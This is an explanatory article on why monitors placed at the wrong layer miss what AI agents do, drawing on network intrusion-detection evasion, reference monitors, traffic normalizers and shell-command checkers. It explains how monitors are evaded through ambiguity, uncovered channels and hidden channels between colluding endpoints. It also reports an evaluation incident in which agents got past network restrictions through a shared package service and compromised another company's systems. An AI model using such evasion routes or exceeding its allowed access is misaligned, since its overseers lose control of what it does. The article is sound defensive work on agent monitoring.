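# Why a monitor at the wrong layer misses what an AI agent does

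## What does a monitor see at each layer?

In computer security, a monitor is a component that observes activity and reports or blocks whatever breaks a rule. Virus scanners and company firewalls contain monitors. People have recently started using them on AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. An agent that can repair a program can also delete the wrong folder or send a password to a stranger, so the people who deploy agents want to know when that happens.

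A monitor normally judges messages or commands that another system, the endpoint, interprets and carries out. The endpoint might be a web server answering a request or a computer running a program. The monitor's verdict is therefore a prediction of what the endpoint will do. *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) made this point about network monitors. A packet (one unit of data on a network) matters less than what the receiving machine does after processing it, but the monitor has access only to the packets.

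A layer is one of several levels at which the same activity can be described. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007) sets out the four layers of ordinary internet traffic. An application produces data, and each layer below wraps it in a larger container. A visit to a web page can therefore be described as a page request, a stream of bytes, a series of addressed packets or signals on a cable. A channel is a route by which a program can affect something or send information, such as a file, a network connection or a message to another program. A choke point is a single place through which a designer intends all the relevant activity to pass, such as an office's only gateway to the internet.

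Intrusion detection systems (IDSs) look for signs of attack. The two main kinds are host IDSs, which run on the machine they protect and use the operating system's records, and network IDSs, which use traffic. Ptacek and Newsham thought that host IDSs get high-level logs but miss low-level network events, and that network IDSs are bad at working out what is happening inside a computer. They doubted that anyone could accurately reconstruct events on a machine just by watching its remote login sessions.

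A monitor's placement also determines whether it can stop anything. A passive monitor receives a copy of the traffic while the original continues to its destination, so it can at best react, for instance by cutting a connection that is already open. Only an inline monitor can hold a message back before it arrives, because, as InformIT's *Introduction to Network-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* explains, the traffic must pass through it. Ptacek and Newsham call passive systems inherently "fail-open," meaning that the network keeps running unmonitored if the monitor breaks down. In a fail-closed arrangement, activity stops when the monitor does. An engineer can build an inline monitor either way, and has to choose between risking an outage and risking a gap in supervision.

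### From a model's output to an effect

A language model only produces output for other software to act on. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, documentation for developers who build on Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." To use a tool, the model emits a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and supplies arguments. Surrounding software, often called the harness, runs the tool and returns the result. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this cycle in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for a user's own computer. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a final answer or a tool call. For a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

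In a harmless case, a developer has changed one function and asks an agent to run the project's test suite, the collection of small programs that check whether the software still works. The model writes a line or two of reasoning, then a tool call to run `make test` from the project's folder in the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. The harness checks the call against the user's permissions and passes it to the shell, which starts a build program called make. Make looks up "test" in one of the project's files and starts the commands listed there, perhaps a compiler and then a Python interpreter that loads four hundred tests.

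To open a file or a connection, each of these programs has to make a request to the operating system, known as a system call. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a monitoring tool for agents, describes the pattern for a bug-fixing task on Linux: openat2 when a program reads a file, and execve when a compiler or a test run starts. If one of the tests fetches sample data from a website, another system call opens a connection, packets leave the machine, and a remote server receives a request that it may answer, refuse or log. The tests then print their output, the harness may shorten or filter it, and the model reads something like "400 passed" and tells the developer that all is well.

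An engineer could put a monitor at any of these stages, and the records would differ a good deal.

| Layer | What it records of the test run | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Model output | Stated reasoning, tool name, the words `make test` | Whether anything ran, and what those words set in motion |
| Harness | The dispatched call and the text that came back | Effects that printed nothing |
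| Shell or interpreter | The commands it interprets and the programs it starts | What those programs do once they are running |
| Operating system | Processes, opened files, connections | Why the agent wanted any of it |
| Network | Addresses, times, sizes, and contents if unencrypted | Everything that stayed on the machine |
| Remote service | The request as the service received it | The rest of the task |

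An agent's lower layers mostly don't contain the information in its higher ones, so moving a monitor down a layer gains some details and loses others. For example, when an agent runs tests, the system calls show which files the tests opened, which the tool call doesn't list, but they don't include the model's explanation of why it wanted to run the tests. Internet layers are different because the packets at the bottom contain the page request from the top, so an observer can in principle rebuild the request if it isn't encrypted.

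Even the top layer is less complete than it looks. For each step of this kind, the Codex records that Bolin reproduces contain a reasoning entry, the call with its command and working directory, and the output. The reasoning entry is a short readable summary plus an encrypted block, so a monitor reading the record on the user's machine can read only the summary. Some tools, such as Anthropic's web search, run on the model provider's own servers. According to Anthropic's documentation, these tools have usually finished running by the time the customer's application sees the record. A monitor inside that application can therefore usually see these calls but not stop them, even if it was designed to.

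In *Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems*, Ji, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how often a security effect in the running program can still be identified in the text the model reads. They took 52 known flaws in open-source software that agents' tools depend on, built a task and an input to trigger each one, and traced its effects from the program up to the model's text. In 51 cases the flaw had a real effect, such as the program reading a file outside its permitted folder. In 32 of the 51, the effect was still identifiable in the model's text. In 15, it entered the path by which the tool returns its result, but the harness then lost it by redacting the sensitive content (nine cases) or by converting an image or other embedded object into a form that no longer showed it (six). In the remaining four, nothing about the effect appeared in the tool's result.

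A monitor that read only what the model reads would have found no trace of 19 of the 51 effects, and one that read the raw tool results would have missed four. This shows that the harness can remove evidence while doing something sensible. For example, redacting secrets before a model reads them is good practice, but it also hides them from any monitor that reads the same text. The counts don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the flaws and arranged for them to be triggered.

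### The reference monitor

The US Air Force faced a related problem half a century earlier, when it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and some of them would be writing their own programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), an expert panel's report, assumed that one of these users was malicious and already had a legitimate account, so keeping outsiders out would not help. It proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by any program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. The list is like a grid, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

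Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that puts this into practice:

1. It must be tamper-proof. If a user can alter the checker, its verdicts are worth nothing.
2. The system must always invoke it. If some programs run with the check suspended, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standards. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* spells out that this includes the operating system itself.
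3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly and that nothing goes around it.

The study then applied this standard to a commercial system of the time, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But a program had to call the operating system to read or write to a device, and most of the operating system ran with the confinement switched off, even while it was acting for that user. The check was therefore not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the checker would not meet the standard either, because it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Anderson thought the success of several exercises in breaking into GCOS III was enough to show that it could be tampered with.

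The same weakness has appeared with agents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper, discusses an incident during OpenAI's internal evaluations in which agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. Network restrictions covered the agents' direct connections, but a shared service that supplied software packages could still send requests out on their behalf. As with GCOS III, a helper with wider powers acted for a confined program, and nothing checked whether the program was allowed to do what the helper did for it. Under the paper's definition, a reference monitor can consist of several checkpoints, provided that together they check every relevant action before it happens and nothing can bypass them, a condition known as complete mediation.

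Anderson's design also has two advantages that monitors of AI agents often lack. It checks a reference at the point where the machine carries it out, which leaves little room for misunderstanding what the program is requesting. And its rules are written in the same terms the check uses, which are the user, the file, and whether the access is a read or a write.

### Three ways to miss something

An agent's monitor can fail in three ways that need different repairs, although a single incident may involve more than one of them.

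An agent may act through a channel that the monitor does not cover. Bolin notes, for example, that the Codex sandbox, which limits access to files and the network, applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools that a user adds through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting outside tools to a model, must enforce their own limits. If the developer's agent ran the test suite through one of those tools, the sandbox's restrictions would not apply.

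A list of tools also doesn't establish which channels exist. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) reports an inventory from one coding agent's session, in which the agent sorted its tools by what they could affect into ten broad classes, from writing a file to reaching a person. The tools visible at the start of the session were 100 short of the full set but still covered all ten classes, partly because the shell alone covered five. The numbers are rough, since they come from a single session and the agent did the sorting, but they are plausible given how much a shell can do. The fix for a missed channel is to find it, then either monitor it or close it.

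In a misreading, the monitor watches the right channel but interprets what it finds there differently from the endpoint. Suppose a test command writes to a folder called `build/output`. The monitor takes that path to start from the project's main folder, while the shell, already working in a subfolder, starts from there. Both readings are reasonable, but they refer to different folders. This can happen by accident, and an attacker can also exploit it. Scarfone and Mell define evasion as disguising an attack, by giving it a different form or pace, without changing what it does to the target. They observe that evasion generally fails if the monitor can see the activity as the target would. That condition is hard to meet, but engineers can try by rewriting the message until only one reading remains, or by giving the monitor better information about the endpoint.

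A monitor can record every action correctly and still be unable to tell whether the activity is allowed. Suppose it records that a process deleted forty files. This is routine cleanup if the test suite created them a minute ago and a disaster if the developer wrote them last week, but the system calls look the same in both cases. Zheng and colleagues claim that a system-level monitor cannot distinguish an agent writing a data-analysis script from a compromised agent writing a malicious program. That slightly overstates the problem, since a monitor that also kept the contents and history of files would have more evidence. But system calls don't show what task the agent was given, so they aren't enough to check a rule like "change only what the task requires".

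This distance between the terms of a rule and the events a monitor can observe is called the semantic gap. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* illustrates it with a web browser. The operating system can control which folders the browser writes to, but only the browser can control which cookies (the small files that identify a visitor) go to which website, because the operating system has no information about what a cookie is for. Watching the same layer more closely will not provide the missing information, which has to come from another layer. In the developer's case, that information is a record of the agent's task and of which files existed before it started.

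## Why can a monitor and an endpoint read the same message differently?

In the late 1990s, researchers studying network IDSs worked out why misreadings like the one of `build/output` happen.

In 1998 Ptacek and Newsham argued that the traffic on a wire contains too little information to show what the receiving machines do with it. The monitor and the target machine receive each packet at slightly different moments, and in the meantime the target may run out of memory and discard the packet. The target may also apply different rules from the monitor. Packets carry a checksum, a number that lets the receiver detect damage. Most operating systems throw away a packet with a wrong checksum, but some older ones might accept it, and the packet alone doesn't show which the target will do.

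Ptacek and Newsham named two errors that follow from this. In an insertion, the monitor accepts data that the endpoint rejects, so the monitor's copy of the conversation contains extra data. In an evasion, the monitor rejects data that the endpoint accepts, so the monitor's copy is missing data. Either error can hide an attack, because most IDSs of the time searched traffic for signatures, which are strings of text that occur in known attacks. One extra or missing letter is enough to prevent a match.

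A monitor that is laxer than the endpoint is open to insertion, but making it stricter than the endpoint opens it to evasion. To avoid both, it would have to be exactly as strict as the endpoint, and a network usually has many endpoints that differ from one another.

Their other complaint was that a passive monitor fails open, and they thought an attacker could cause this fairly easily. Each endpoint processes only its own traffic, but the monitor has to track every endpoint's conversations at once, so it tends to run out of capacity first. It then drops packets while the network keeps running. Letting the monitor respond to attacks can make things worse. Many of the products they tested could block an address that seemed to be the source of an attack, so an attacker who forged the sender's address could make such a product cut its own network off from services it needed.

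### The tests of 1998

Ptacek and Newsham tested four popular commercial products: RealSecure, NetRanger, SessionWall-3 and Network Flight Recorder (NFR), which was a general monitoring engine rather than a finished IDS. Most of the tests sent a target machine the same string, the signature of a well-known attack on web servers, and varied only how the packets carried it. The target printed whatever it received, so if it printed the string and the product raised no alarm, the product had missed it.

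All four products detected the string in ordinary packets, but none detected it when it arrived in fragments, the smaller pieces that network equipment may split a packet into when it is too big for the next link. This was a surprisingly basic failure, because fragmentation is a standard part of the internet's design and every receiving machine must be able to reassemble fragments.

A product can have the right component and still fail. In a separate test, NFR reassembled a fragmented packet, but its signature search didn't work on connections that arrived in fragments. RealSecure's attack detection and session replay functions reconstructed the same traffic differently, so an administrator who replayed a session to check an alarm could have seen a conversation that neither the detector nor the target had received.

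The results aren't a ranking of the products. A single bug could make a product fail a whole group of tests, as happened with fragments, and the researchers could run only part of their suite on NetRanger because they had to borrow another organisation's copy.

### Three sources of ambiguity

Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, traced the ambiguities that an attacker can exploit to three sources.

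One reason is incomplete analysis, where the monitor's programmers haven't covered everything that the protocol (the agreed rules for a kind of communication) allows. The failures with fragments in 1998 are an example, and a monitor that reassembles fragments only when they arrive in order would be another.

Another reason is that the monitor may not know which system is at the endpoint. Standards don't settle every case, and systems handle the gaps differently. For example, two fragments can overlap and contain different data for the part they share. The specifications of IPv4 and TCP, two of the internet's basic protocols, don't forbid this or specify which version the receiver should keep. Some operating systems keep the older data, some keep the newer, and some discard both. *Overlapping IPv4, IPv6, and TCP data* (Aubard, Mazel and colleagues, 2025) reports 15 different behaviours among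 23 implementations. The same problem occurs in higher layers. *Evasion Techniques* (Cheng, Lin and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a backslash in a web address, which Microsoft's IIS web server accepts as an ordinary slash and the Apache web server does not. Unless the monitor has a record of which server is running, it cannot work out which file the request names.

The remaining source of difference is missing information about the network path to the target. Every packet carries a limit on how many routers may pass it along. If the target lies beyond that limit, a monitor closer to the sender receives a packet that never reaches the target. To predict this, the monitor needs an accurate map of the network between itself and the target.

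Better analysis fixes only the first problem, incomplete analysis. When a message arrives in fragments, all the pieces are in the traffic and the standard explains how they fit together, so a programmer can write the missing code. When the endpoint or path is unknown, the missing fact isn't in the traffic. Ptacek and Newsham list nine ambiguities. Resolving six of them requires knowing the target's operating system, two require the layout of the network, and one requires the target's configuration. The attacker may have better information than the monitor because, as Handley and colleagues point out, an attacker can probe a particular target to find out how it behaves, perhaps too subtly for anyone to notice.

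### A payment in May

The same problem can occur outside networks. Suppose a company forbids payments in May, and a monitor checks each payment order on its way to the bank. One order gives the payment date as 04/05/2026. Month-first and day-first dates are both common. The monitor reads the month first, takes the date as 5 April and lets the order through. The bank reads the day first and pays on 4 May, which breaks the company's rule.

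All three sources of ambiguity can occur in this example. A monitor that searched only for the word "May" would have incomplete analysis, which a programmer could fix by adding support for numeric dates. The bank's date convention is a fact about the endpoint, and studying the order more closely won't reveal it. If the company sends a cancellation an hour later, the path becomes a third source of ambiguity, because the monitor has a copy of the cancellation but no evidence that it reached the bank in time.

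Ambiguities multiply. Suppose the monitor lacks four facts:

- whether the bank puts the day or the month first
- whether the bank goes by its own time zone or the customer's
- whether it pays on the named day or the next working day
- whether the cancellation arrived in time

Each question has two possible answers, and the answers are independent, so the order has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible readings. Ten such questions would give 1,024.

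Most of these differences don't affect whether the payment breaks the rule, though. The time zone can move the payment by a day and the working-day convention by a few days, but neither can move 5 April or 4 May into another month. The payment breaks the rule only if the bank puts the day first and the cancellation came too late, as in 4 of the 16 readings. Once the monitor confirms that the bank puts the month first, it can approve the order without checking anything else, because the rule allows all eight remaining readings. If the bank puts the day first, the monitor still has to check whether the cancellation came in time.

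### When is a verdict reliable?

The same reasoning applies to any monitor. Let x be what the monitor sees, and let s be the facts about the endpoint and its surroundings that the monitor does not see. In the payment example, x is the order and the cancellation, and s includes the bank's date convention and whether the cancellation arrived. In the `build/output` example, x is the path and s includes the shell's working folder. The message's effect depends on both x and s, so we can write it as E(x,s). The rule divides effects into allowed and forbidden.

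A verdict based on x alone is reliable only if the correct verdict is the same for every s that the monitor cannot rule out. Suppose that s₁ and s₂ both fit everything the monitor has, and that the rule allows E(x,s₁) but forbids E(x,s₂). The monitor receives the same input in both cases, so if it approves, it is wrong when s₂ is true, and if it blocks, it is wrong when s₁ is true. More computing power can't distinguish the two cases, and choosing at random only spreads the errors across both.

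If every remaining s gives the same answer, a monitor that computes E correctly will reach the right verdict. This explains how the three sources of ambiguity differ. With incomplete analysis, the monitor gets E wrong even when it has all the information it needs. With an unknown endpoint or path, too many values of s remain possible, and even a perfect calculation of E can only show that they disagree. Ptacek and Newsham's definition of ambiguity is close to this condition. They call a problem in traffic analysis ambiguous if an important conclusion about a packet can't be reached without a second source of information.

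Assuming the most likely reading is a sensible way for a monitor to limit accidents, but it works badly against an attacker. If nearly all banks put the month first, the monitor could assume that this one does too. An attacker chooses x and may already have found out s, in which case they can pick messages for which that assumption is wrong.

The pattern also appears elsewhere in computer security. *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps* (2026) gives the example of a web application that treats a visitor's input as plain text and passes it to another program, which interprets it as commands. The application's check may be fine for text but useless for commands.

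### Four remedies

The condition suggests four things a defender can do: restrict x, learn s, observe E, or refuse ambiguous input.

Restricting x means allowing only messages that every endpoint reads in the same way. The company and the bank could agree to write "4 May 2026" and reject anything else. *Layer Order Semantics for Automata-Based Cybersecurity* (2026) proves a result of this kind for web requests. A request can mark where its contents end by stating their length in advance or by sending them in labelled chunks. The parser, the part of a program that works out a message's structure, has to find that end. If the request uses at most one of these methods, and uses it in the standard form, every parser in the paper's model finds the same end. The proof applies to real software only as far as that software behaves like the parsers in the model.

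A restriction also needs someone to enforce it. The standard for IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing protocol, has banned overlapping fragments since 2017. But Aubard, Mazel and colleagues found in *Overlapping data in network protocols* (2025) that Windows, Linux, FreeBSD and Solaris still accepted some kinds of overlap. Handley and colleagues proposed enforcing restrictions in transit with a normalizer, a device that rewrites traffic so that it can be read only one way.

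To learn s, the company could ask the bank which date convention it uses. Network operators can similarly give the monitor a profile of each machine it protects, but the profile must be accurate and current. As the payment example shows, the monitor needs only enough of the hidden facts for the rule to give the same result in every remaining possibility.

Observing E means looking at the result instead of predicting it. The company could check its bank statement for the actual date of payment, but by then the money has gone. An endpoint can sometimes report how it has read a message before it acts. Cheng and colleagues describe a web server that decodes a request and sends the decoded version back to the IDS for inspection. The IDS then doesn't have to predict the decoding, but this can prevent harm only if the server waits for a verdict.

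Finally, the monitor can refuse anything ambiguous. It could return an order dated 04/05/2026 with a request to write the month in words. It could accept 20/08/2026, since there is no twentieth month, and 05/05/2026, which is 5 May under either convention. The monitor doesn't need information about which reading the bank will use, but it does need a complete enough list of possible readings to detect a conflict. It also has to be inline. How disruptive this is depends on how often honest people send ambiguous messages.

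### Does odd traffic give the attacker away?

If hardly anyone except attackers sends ambiguous traffic, a monitor could treat the ambiguity itself as the warning sign, even when it cannot tell what the message means. Ptacek and Newsham thought that connections made up entirely of overlapping pieces were "almost certainly attacks", and they wanted monitors to report them. But they didn't think an IDS could be built around such reports, since an administrator would learn that someone is attacking a machine but not how.

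Handley and colleagues raised the same problem of lost detail. They also noted that real networks carry a good deal of very strange but harmless traffic, including overlapping fragments that contradict each other. An alarm for odd traffic will therefore often be false.

In *A Tool for Offline and Live Testing of Evasion Resilience*, Juan, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) recorded all the traffic at a research institute in Berkeley for 24 hours in March 2007 and ran three open-source IDSs on it: Bro (since renamed Zeek) and two versions of Snort. They set all three to ignore attacks and report only anomalies and possible evasion. Bro reported 26,509 events, Snort 2.6 reported 228,640, and Snort 2.8 reported 8,305. Even the lowest total is about one event every ten seconds, far more than a person could investigate.

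These totals are a poor measure of how much traffic was truly ambiguous, so they support Handley and colleagues less strongly than they first appear to. Snort 2.6 reported 161,862 events of a single type that had been wrong every time it appeared in the researchers' controlled tests, an error the newer version fixed. Over four-fifths of Bro's events concerned gaps in the data, such as missing pieces of a conversation, rather than two versions that disagreed. Bro reported only one case all day in which a sender repeated some data with different contents, and the researchers found that the inconsistency was real but not malicious.

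An alarm for that one condition would have raised only one false alarm at the institute that day. The reply about harmless odd traffic is therefore strong against an alarm for anything unusual, but much weaker against an alarm for conflicting copies of the same data. A day's traffic at one institute is too little evidence to be sure, and the researchers didn't establish that the other events were harmless. In 2025 Aubard and colleagues still knew of no systematic study of whether conflicting overlaps occur in ordinary traffic and, if so, whether they are benign. Refusing them may well disrupt little legitimate traffic, but a network operator would be wise to measure this locally before turning on such a rule.

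### How later studies tested monitors

Juan and colleagues complained that vendors published a lot about the speed of their products but very little about how well they resisted evasion. They built idsprobe, a framework for testing that resistance automatically. It takes a recording of a normal connection that contains a known string and produces many altered copies, some with real ambiguities and some with harmless oddities such as an exact repetition. It then runs a monitor on the original and every copy, and compares the outputs. Because the string doesn't have to come from an attack, idsprobe can test how a monitor reconstructs traffic without also testing its attack signatures.

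Juan and colleagues made 196 test files from five recordings and ran them through Bro and Snort 2.6. Both monitors recognised the string in the same cases. When two copies of some data conflicted, both searched only one copy, which is correct for some endpoints and wrong for others. They differed more in whether they reported the conflict. Bro did so correctly, while Snort missed the more careful alterations and, in one test, reported a change that hadn't happened. Snort 2.8 fixed some false reports but did not report a conflict that Snort 2.6 had flagged, so a good result for one version does little to guarantee a good result for the next.

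Cheng and colleagues tested Snort and two commercial products, whose results they anonymised. To test altered packet delivery, they used a real attack on a vulnerable mail server and checked whether it still succeeded after each alteration. This matters because an altered attack that no longer works hasn't evaded anything. In the terms used above, they measured E as well as the monitor's verdict.

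Cheng and colleagues tried twenty ways of altering the packets that delivered the attack. All three products handled eighteen of them, including fragmentation, which had defeated every product in 1998. The other two got past all three products, and the researchers attributed both to splitting the data into small pieces. They read Snort's source code and found that Snort had reassembled too little of the message to match the whole signature. The products did worse when the researchers rewrote the contents rather than the packets. In a test with attacks on databases, all three caught changes in spacing but missed the other four ways of disguising the text.

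At least in Snort, most of these misses came from incomplete analysis. Snort had received every piece of the message but lacked a component to decode the disguised text. Fourteen years after Ptacek and Newsham's paper, careful programming could still have prevented many of the misses.

The good results for conflicting data need more caution, because a test with one target covers only one value of s. Snort's success shows that it resolved the conflict the same way as the target in the experiment, but a different operating system might have resolved it differently. This matters less for the two commercial products, because they rewrote the traffic in transit and left less for the target to resolve.

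Aubard and colleagues compared monitors with targets across twelve combinations of four operating system families and three protocols, giving each monitor the best available profile of the target. Snort still disagreed with the target about some overlapping data in six combinations, and Suricata, another open-source IDS, did so in nine. In five of Snort's six and seven of Suricata's nine, an attacker could only make the monitor see malicious data that the target had ignored, which might cause a false alarm. In the other three cases, one for Snort and two for Suricata, the target could receive an attack that the monitor had not seen.

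## Does rewriting input into one unambiguous form solve the problem?

Rewriting works well when the ambiguity lies in how the pieces of a message fit together. In *Network Intrusion Detection*, Handley and colleagues proposed a normalizer that does this rewriting. It sits on the link between the internet and an organisation's network, so incoming traffic goes through the normalizer and then past the monitor before reaching the machines inside. The normalizer is meant only to remove ambiguity from what those machines receive, not to decide who may reach them, as a firewall does.

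A sender can transmit the same part of a data stream twice with different contents. As with overlapping fragments, receivers differ in which copy they keep. The normalizer stores the first copy as it forwards it. If the second copy differs, the normalizer overwrites it with the first before sending it on. The monitor and the endpoint both receive the first version twice, so it doesn't matter which copy the endpoint keeps. If the first copy is lost after passing the normalizer, the corrected second copy delivers the same data.

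Handley and colleagues give an example in which a sender transmits two versions of each of four letters. A receiver could end up with any of 16 strings, including "root", "nice" and "rice". After normalization, the only possible result is "noct". This isn't a word and may not be what the sender intended, but the monitor only needs to have the same text as the endpoint. A monitor can wrongly predict how the endpoint will read an ambiguous message, so the normalizer changes the message to allow only one reading.

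### Seventy-three corrections

Handley and colleagues worked out which corrections a normalizer should make by going through each protocol's header, the block of addresses, lengths and settings at the front of a packet. For each field in the header, they considered its possible values, what those values mean and how an attacker might exploit them. They then looked for a way for the normalizer to prevent this and considered how it would affect legitimate traffic.

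A few of their answers for IPv4 give the flavour:

- If the length field gives a larger number than the packet's real length, the normalizer discards the packet.
- If a bit that the standard requires to be zero is set to one, the normalizer sets it back to zero. It doesn't discard the packet, because a later standard might find a use for that bit, and connections that tried to use it should still work.
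- If a packet arrives in fragments, the normalizer puts them together itself and forwards the result, so the monitor never has to deal with overlaps.
- If the packet's limit on routers is low, the normalizer raises it until the packet can reach any machine inside. The monitor then doesn't need a map of the internal network to work out which packets will arrive.

They identified 73 normalizations: 38 for TCP, 24 for IP and the rest for two simpler protocols. Their program, norm, carried out 54 of them. Many address attacks that seem very unlikely, and at least one, which clears some unused padding, addresses no known attack. They included these because removing an ambiguity can block an attack that the normalizer's designers never thought of. This policy is sensible when the correction has no drawbacks.

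Going through the headers ensures that nobody forgets a field, but it doesn't cover everything. Handley and colleagues stopped at the layers that deliver data between machines, because a normalizer can't track the state of every application that receives the data. Even within those layers, they found an ambiguity they couldn't remove. TCP lets a sender mark a place in the data as urgent, and some programs take the marked character out of the ordinary text. If a sender transmits "robot" with the mark on the "b", the receiving program gets either "robot" or "root". Both readings are valid, and which one the program gets depends on one of its own settings, which isn't in the traffic.

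### Could it keep up?

Norm was about 4,800 lines of code. Handley and colleagues tested its speed on a PC that had a 1.1 GHz processor and cost under $1,000. They loaded 100,000 packets recorded on Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's internet link into the PC's memory and timed norm as it moved them from one part of memory to another. With every check switched on, norm processed 101,000 packets, or 397 megabits, a second. Copying the packets without inspecting them was about seven times as fast. Norm made 112,308 changes, more than one per packet on average, but most were simple, such as raising the limit on how many routers a packet can pass through.

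They concluded that a PC like this could serve a link carrying 100 megabits a second in each direction. That was a projection, since the test left out receiving packets from a network and sending them out again. The test also used ordinary traffic. When they cut the packets into tiny fragments and shuffled them thoroughly, the rate fell to 41 megabits a second, and they accepted that a normalizer under such an attack might have to drop some traffic.

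To check norm's corrections, they also edited a recording to contain a particular oddity, ran it through norm, and then ran the output through norm again. The second pass should change nothing, because a message already in standard form needs no correction.

### What the network pays for it

A normalizer has to store something about every open connection. It holds fragments until it has the whole packet, and it holds data until the receiver confirms that it arrived. An attacker can try to fill this memory. Because traffic passes through the normalizer, it can fail closed and drop whatever it has no room to check. This protects the monitor, but an attacker who fills the memory may be able to cut off legitimate users' connections.

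Handley and colleagues suggested several ways to limit the damage. The normalizer can cap the memory for fragments and discard the oldest, and it can give up on connections that make no progress. During an attack, it can wait to start tracking a connection until a machine inside the network has taken part in it. Dharmapurikar and Paxson (2005), in *Robust TCP Stream Reassembly in the Presence of Adversaries*, later studied the same problem for systems that put TCP data back in order. They found that careful design could greatly reduce the harm from an attack but couldn't eliminate it. They also derived equations for how many hijacked machines an attacker would need to cause more disruption than the operator was willing to accept. An attack on the normalizer's processor is less worrying, because it slows traffic without letting any ambiguity through.

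Restarts also cause trouble, because the normalizer loses its records of connections that are still open. An earlier device of the same type expected every connection to begin with the usual opening exchange, so a restart would have cut off every connection already in progress. Handley and colleagues found a less disruptive method. When a packet arrives from outside for an unfamiliar connection, the normalizer removes the data and forwards the rest to the machine inside to check whether the connection exists. If the machine confirms it, the normalizer starts a new record. The sender gets no acknowledgment for the removed data, so it sends the data again.

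But a normalizer that restarts can't recover some of the information it loses. At the start of a connection, two machines can agree on a scale for how much data each will accept at once, and they never repeat it. Without the scale, the normalizer can't work out which packets the receiver will reject. It must either keep its records somewhere that survives a restart or stop all machines from using the scale, which slows down fast long-distance connections. Operators should expect this problem, because they have to restart monitoring systems from time to time to change settings or free up memory.

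Normalization can also break legitimate tools. Engineers use traceroute to find the path to a machine. It sends packets with low limits on how many routers they may pass through, and notes which router reports each packet's expiry. If the normalizer raises those limits, packets that should have expired inside the network no longer do, and traceroute stops working properly. The limits also prevent packets from circulating forever when a fault sends them round in a loop. If the loop includes a normalizer that keeps raising the limits, the packets may never expire.

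Handley and colleagues distinguished corrections like this from harmless ones. When two copies of a fragment conflict, something has already gone wrong, so dropping one doesn't disrupt a working connection. A packet with a low limit, however, is legal, and altering it takes something away from the sender. The researchers left such choices to each organisation but warned that people tend to undervalue the original behaviour and give it up for short-term convenience.

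### A payment on the wrong day

An ambiguous date is more like the low limit than the conflicting fragments, because 04/05/2026 is a legitimate date and the person who wrote it usually meant one particular day. Suppose the company that forbids payments in May installs a normalizer between its clerks and its monitor. The normalizer reads every date month first and rewrites it in the international format, so 04/05/2026 becomes 2026-04-05. The monitor and the bank now both read 5 April, whatever the bank's own date convention, so the monitor can enforce the rule reliably.

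However, a clerk who meant 4 May has now paid 29 days early. If another clerk writes 05/04/2026 to mean 5 April, the normalizer turns it into 4 May, and the monitor blocks a payment that the rule allows. The monitor judged both rewritten orders correctly, but the normalizer had rewritten them incorrectly. A later check can find that mistake only if it has other evidence of what the clerk wanted.

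Sending both orders back to the clerks would have avoided the errors and caused a short delay. Rewriting makes more sense for packets, because a hundred thousand arrive each second and there is nobody to ask what they mean. AI agents seem closer to the clerks. A harness can refuse an ambiguous command and explain why, and the model can try again a few seconds later in the required form. So a designer should probably lean towards refusing ambiguous commands rather than rewriting them, unless refusals are so frequent that the agent can't get its work done.

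### Which side of the monitor?

A normalizer only helps monitors that come after it. Incoming traffic passes through the normalizer before it reaches the monitor, but outgoing traffic reaches the monitor first, in its original state. Handley and colleagues pointed out that a machine inside the network could therefore attack one outside and exploit ambiguities that the monitor had no protection against. They suggested putting a second normalizer on the other side of the monitor, or building the monitor into the normalizer.

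With AI agents, the main concern is usually what the agent sends out, so any rewriting has to happen between the model and the monitor. The endpoint then has to receive the same rewritten version.

Even a well-placed normalizer relies on at least one end of the conversation being honest. Handley and colleagues wrote that if an attacker controls both ends, a normalizer or monitor can do little to stop the two machines from communicating through encryption or some other hidden channel. The two ends can give a message any private meaning. Suppose a clerk and an accomplice at the bank have agreed that "office plants" in the reference line means "ignore the date and pay in May". The payment would still go out in May even if the normalizer rewrote every date into one unambiguous format.

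An agent with a shell can be in a similar position without an accomplice. When it writes a test file and later runs it, it has chosen both the command and what the command will do. This is usually normal programming, but it means that a standard form for the command doesn't cover the contents of the file, which the agent also controls.

### Shell commands in a standard form

*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies rewriting to the commands an agent sends to a shell. CARE is a checker that receives each command after the model issues it and before the shell runs it. It also has the locations of the project folder and the user's home folder, and can look up where file system shortcuts lead. It has no access to the user's request, the model's reasoning or earlier commands.

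CARE starts by rewriting the command. Shells let you write the same command in many ways, using different quotation marks, encodings or nested shells. CARE applies a fixed series of rules that remove as much of this variation as they can, without running anything. Like norm's corrections, the rules are meant to change nothing when applied a second time. CARE keeps the original command alongside the rewritten one so that later checks can use either.

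It then parses the result and gives it four scores between 0 and 1. They cover the command's structure, the kind of action, the files it touches and whether it matches any of 139 known risky patterns. The file score depends on what the command does there. For example, reading a file in a sensitive system folder scores 0.10 and writing to one scores 0.70. The total is a weighted sum:

total = 0.3 × action + 0.3 × files + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure

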